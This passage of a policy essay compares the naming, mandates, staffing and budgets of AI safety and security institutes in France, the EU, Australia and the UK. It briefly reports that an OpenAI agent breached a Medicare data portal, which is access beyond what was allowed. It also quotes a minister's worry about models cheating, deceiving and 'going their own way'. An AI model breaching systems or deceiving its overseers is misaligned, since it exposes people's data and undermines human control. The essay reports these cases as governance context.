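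The laboratory is one of INESIA's four members. It says it has more than 15 years' experience of measuring AI and has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of robots and of systems that process language and images. The other members are ANSSI, the national cyber security agency; Inria, a public research institute for computer science; and PEReN, a government unit with expertise in digital platforms.

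The UK institute and France's INESIA do similar work but are organised differently. The UK institute has its own staff and budget, and works with the security services through partnerships. INESIA brings together bodies that already had staff and expertise, under officials whose ordinary job is national security. By that measure, INESIA was closer to the security state at its founding than the UK institute was after its renaming, since the UK institute remained in a science and technology department for another 17 months.

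The work of Britain's institute and France's INESIA overlaps most in model evaluation and cyber security. The British institute also funds outside research on loss of control and runs experiments on persuasion. INESIA's two aims are broad enough to allow such work but do not require it. The two countries' cooperation predates both current names, as AISI and Inria became partners in February 2024.

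French ministers justified INESIA much as others justified a "safety" institute. The *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a French government text, presents it as one of the resources needed to "create trust" in AI. Clara Chappaz, the minister responsible, wanted people to be able to use AI "in confidence". In Canada, François-Philippe Champagne told The Logic that users "need to feel that this new technology is safe and secure", and he expected trust to raise adoption and productivity. Narayan gave almost the same reason for the Network's work on measurement. Because politicians used this argument equally for "safety", "*sécurité*" and "measurement", it doesn't explain why any of them chose one word over another.

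### The EU unit that can impose penalties

The European Commission's AI Office has a unit called "AI Safety". When the Commission unveiled the office in 2024, EUbusiness reported that this unit would identify the systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models, meaning dangers large enough to affect society. MLex still used that name for the unit in December 2025, and there is no sign of a change since.

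The EU unit differs from an AI safety institute because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their developers and apply sanctions. In Paris, Vance complained about foreign governments tightening rules on American companies, which the Commission could do and the UK institute could not. The EU had less to gain from a softer name, because companies facing fines would care little about what the unit was called.

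The name is also weak evidence of how seriously the Commission took the work. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reports that the post of head of AI safety had been vacant since the office was set up in June 2024. So for about 18 months the EU had a safety unit without a permanent head, while Britain's "security" institute was publishing research on alignment. The Commission may simply have struggled to recruit, since public salaries are lower than those in the AI industry.

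Staffing has also been an issue since then. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives the number working on AI safety in 2026. The figure came out when the Commission was asked whether it had enough technical skill to deal with models like Anthropic's Mythos. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen answered that the office could make access to models mandatory where necessary from August 2026. The 40 people working on AI safety are well below half the number of technical staff at the UK institute, which has to ask developers for access.

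### Australia adopts the word in November 2025

Australia is the most informative case because inertia can't fully explain its choice of "safety". The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, nine months after Britain had dropped the word and almost six months after the United States had. The Network dropped it about ten days later, at a meeting in San Diego.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) contains briefings for ministers released under freedom of information law. In the late November briefing, officials planned to use the San Diego meeting to promote the new institute. In the next, from February 2026, they used the Network's new name but kept "safety" in the institute's name, so they had evidently noticed the change and did not feel obliged to follow it.

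Australian ministers gave several reasons for founding the institute. At an informal press conference, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (Ayres, 2025), industry and science minister Tim Ayres said that it would advise on gaps in regulation and test models "to keep Australians safe". His colleague Andrew Charlton said the government was delivering on a commitment from the Seoul summit of May 2024. He also argued that any rules written now would be out of date within a year, so the government needed people who could keep learning. In the official announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), they added that the institute would make the public more confident about using AI.

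Neither minister explained the word "safety" or mentioned that other countries had dropped it. The main reason for using it is probably the promise made in Seoul. In May 2024 "AI safety institute" was the normal term for such a body, and a government that wants credit for keeping a promise has an incentive to use the promise's original wording. This is a form of inertia, though a weaker one than keeping the name of an existing body.

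The word "safety" also suited voters. "Keeping Australians Safe" was a pillar of the forthcoming National AI Plan, and Ayres acknowledged at the press conference that some Australians were apprehensive about AI at work. He thought their experience of social media contributed to this. Ayres and Charlton may have chosen "safety" partly to please people at home, just as Kyle may have chosen "security" partly to please Washington. The signalling reading can therefore explain why one government adopts the word as easily as why another drops it.

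Australia's choice weakens the argument that allies of the United States had to avoid the word "safety" or be shut out. Australia is a close ally, and in February 2025 it signed the Paris statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign. It then founded a "safety" institute in the first year of an American administration that disliked the word, and it remained in the Network with the Americans. However, Australia had much less to lose than Britain, whose institute had been testing American models before their release since 2024.

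### Australian and British tasks in 2026

The Australian briefing of February 2026 is detailed enough to compare with the UK institute's work that year. Charlton and Narayan had also just signed a memorandum between the two countries on shared testing methods and joint research, while Australia was still setting up its institute. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, both countries would also support the Network. Ayres and Charlton called the partners "our AI Safety and Security Institutes" and saw no difficulty in the different names.

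| Task | Australian AI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | One of four teams; in-house testing planned by 30 April 2026 | Regular tests, including Mythos Preview in April |
| Research | "Safety-related research" on capabilities, risks and ways that models fail | Cyber-attacks, loss of control, persuasion, testing methods |
| Watching for harm in everyday use | One team tracks emerging risks and actual harms | Some research on social effects |
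| Advice to regulators and other agencies | Two of the four teams | Advice to ministers and departments, but not the main subject of its published work |
| Bias and fairness | Ministers mentioned legal standards of fairness | Excluded by Kyle |
| Intelligence services | One team works with them | Several partnerships |
| Grants to outside researchers | None in the plan | 60 alignment projects |

The first two rows overlap heavily. Officials in Canberra wanted staff to find out what advanced models can do and how they go wrong. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) quotes Charlton describing the institute that July as "a national testing capability". He was worried about models "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". This is loss of control, the subject on which the UK institute published most in 2026.

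The bodies differ most clearly in which harms they should look for. Australian officials asked their institute to help ensure that no risks or harms "are overlooked" across government, whereas Kyle had named two subjects that his institute should leave alone. Ayres and Charlton also connected the Australian institute with fairness, which is close to one of the subjects Kyle excluded. The names match the mandates here, which is the best support in this comparison for the view that names track mandates.

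That support comes from plans, though, since the Australian column mostly describes what officials intended in February, while the British one describes finished work. The UK institute had published almost nothing on bias when it was called a safety institute. The Australian institute might also publish little on it once staff have to choose between studying fairness and studying the next model with dangerous cyber skills.

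Size explains many of the other differences. Australia gave its institute A$29.8 million over four years. That is about A$7.5 million a year, or less than £4 million at two Australian dollars to the pound, around one-sixteenth of what Britain spends. Whatever its name, a body with so little money can't run a large grant programme or build complex cyber ranges for models to attack. It therefore makes sense for half of its teams to pass on knowledge to agencies with more staff. Canada's institute is also small by British standards, with C$50 million over five years according to HRD's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

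The Australian institute kept its name, but its role then began to change. In November 2025 Ayres and Charlton had promised that it would be able to "ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". By February 2026 officials were describing it as a branch of a department, with no statutory powers and no role in enforcement. In September the government learned that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

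On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a separate AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Companies would have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations and that the government planned to introduce the legislation in parliament in 2027.

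If parliament agrees, the institute will go from testing models with developers' consent to testing them under a law. This would be a larger change than any that accompanied the British or American renamings. Although a security breach prompted the plan, the government put "safety" in the regulator's title.
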